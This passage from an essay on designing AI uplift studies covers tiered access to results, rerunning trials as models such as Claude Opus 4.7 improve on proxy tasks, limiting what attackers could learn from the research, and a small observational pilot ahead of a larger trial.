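The results should be divided in the same way. The public needs to know the overall effect with its interval, how many people left the study, and any harm to participants. A breakdown of where AI helps most is valuable to developers but might also interest an attacker, so access to it should depend on who is asking and why. Paskov and colleagues' interviewees favoured this kind of tiered access over having to choose between publishing everything and keeping everything secret. An outsider with full access should check the analysis, particularly if an AI company paid for the study.

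The study's findings will soon be out of date. Before Project Fetch in August 2025, Anthropic's staff confirmed that Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the project's tasks by itself. Less than a year later, Claude Opus 4.7 completed some of them about 20 times faster than the quickest human team, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Makes 'Fetch' Happen As New Claude Models Beat Human Teams*. A researcher only connected the laptop, entered the first prompt, and approved commands and transitions between tasks.

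Researchers should therefore run each new model alone on the proxy tasks, which requires no participants except the helpers. They should repeat the full trial when the model's performance jumps. Each repeat needs a new internet-only arm because people and websites change too. Researchers should also keep the original arm's results in the comparison, or they could miss a series of small increases.

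### Could the study do more harm than good?

Such research could teach attackers. The proposed tasks limit that danger because participants learn to plan outings and direct errands, which anyone can practise with a commercial product. The tests of safeguards and the detailed findings about where AI helps are more dangerous, so only vetted staff should have access to them. If a task would be informative only if it came close to a real attack, researchers should drop it and accept the gap in the evidence.

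The objection about false precision is harder to answer. People would repeat a finding that AI "doubles success" more often than the warning that it came from tasks with coloured blocks and library books, and they could mistake a range built partly on expert opinion for a measurement. Romero-Severson and colleagues would go further and drop formal hypothesis testing from uplift studies, because people and circumstances vary too much. They prefer to observe closely how people use AI and where they go wrong. Observation is better for finding out why AI helps, but it can't distinguish a moderate effect from luck. A developer or government deciding whether to restrict agents would want to know both why AI helps and whether the effect is real.

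A sensible compromise is to run a mainly observational pilot with a few dozen people before committing to a larger trial. The pilot could show whether the tasks work and whether participants fail for reasons that resemble those in real plots. If the reasons differ, a trial with 800 people would give a more precise result but still not measure uplift to real attacks, and the money would be better spent on attack records and the study of choices.
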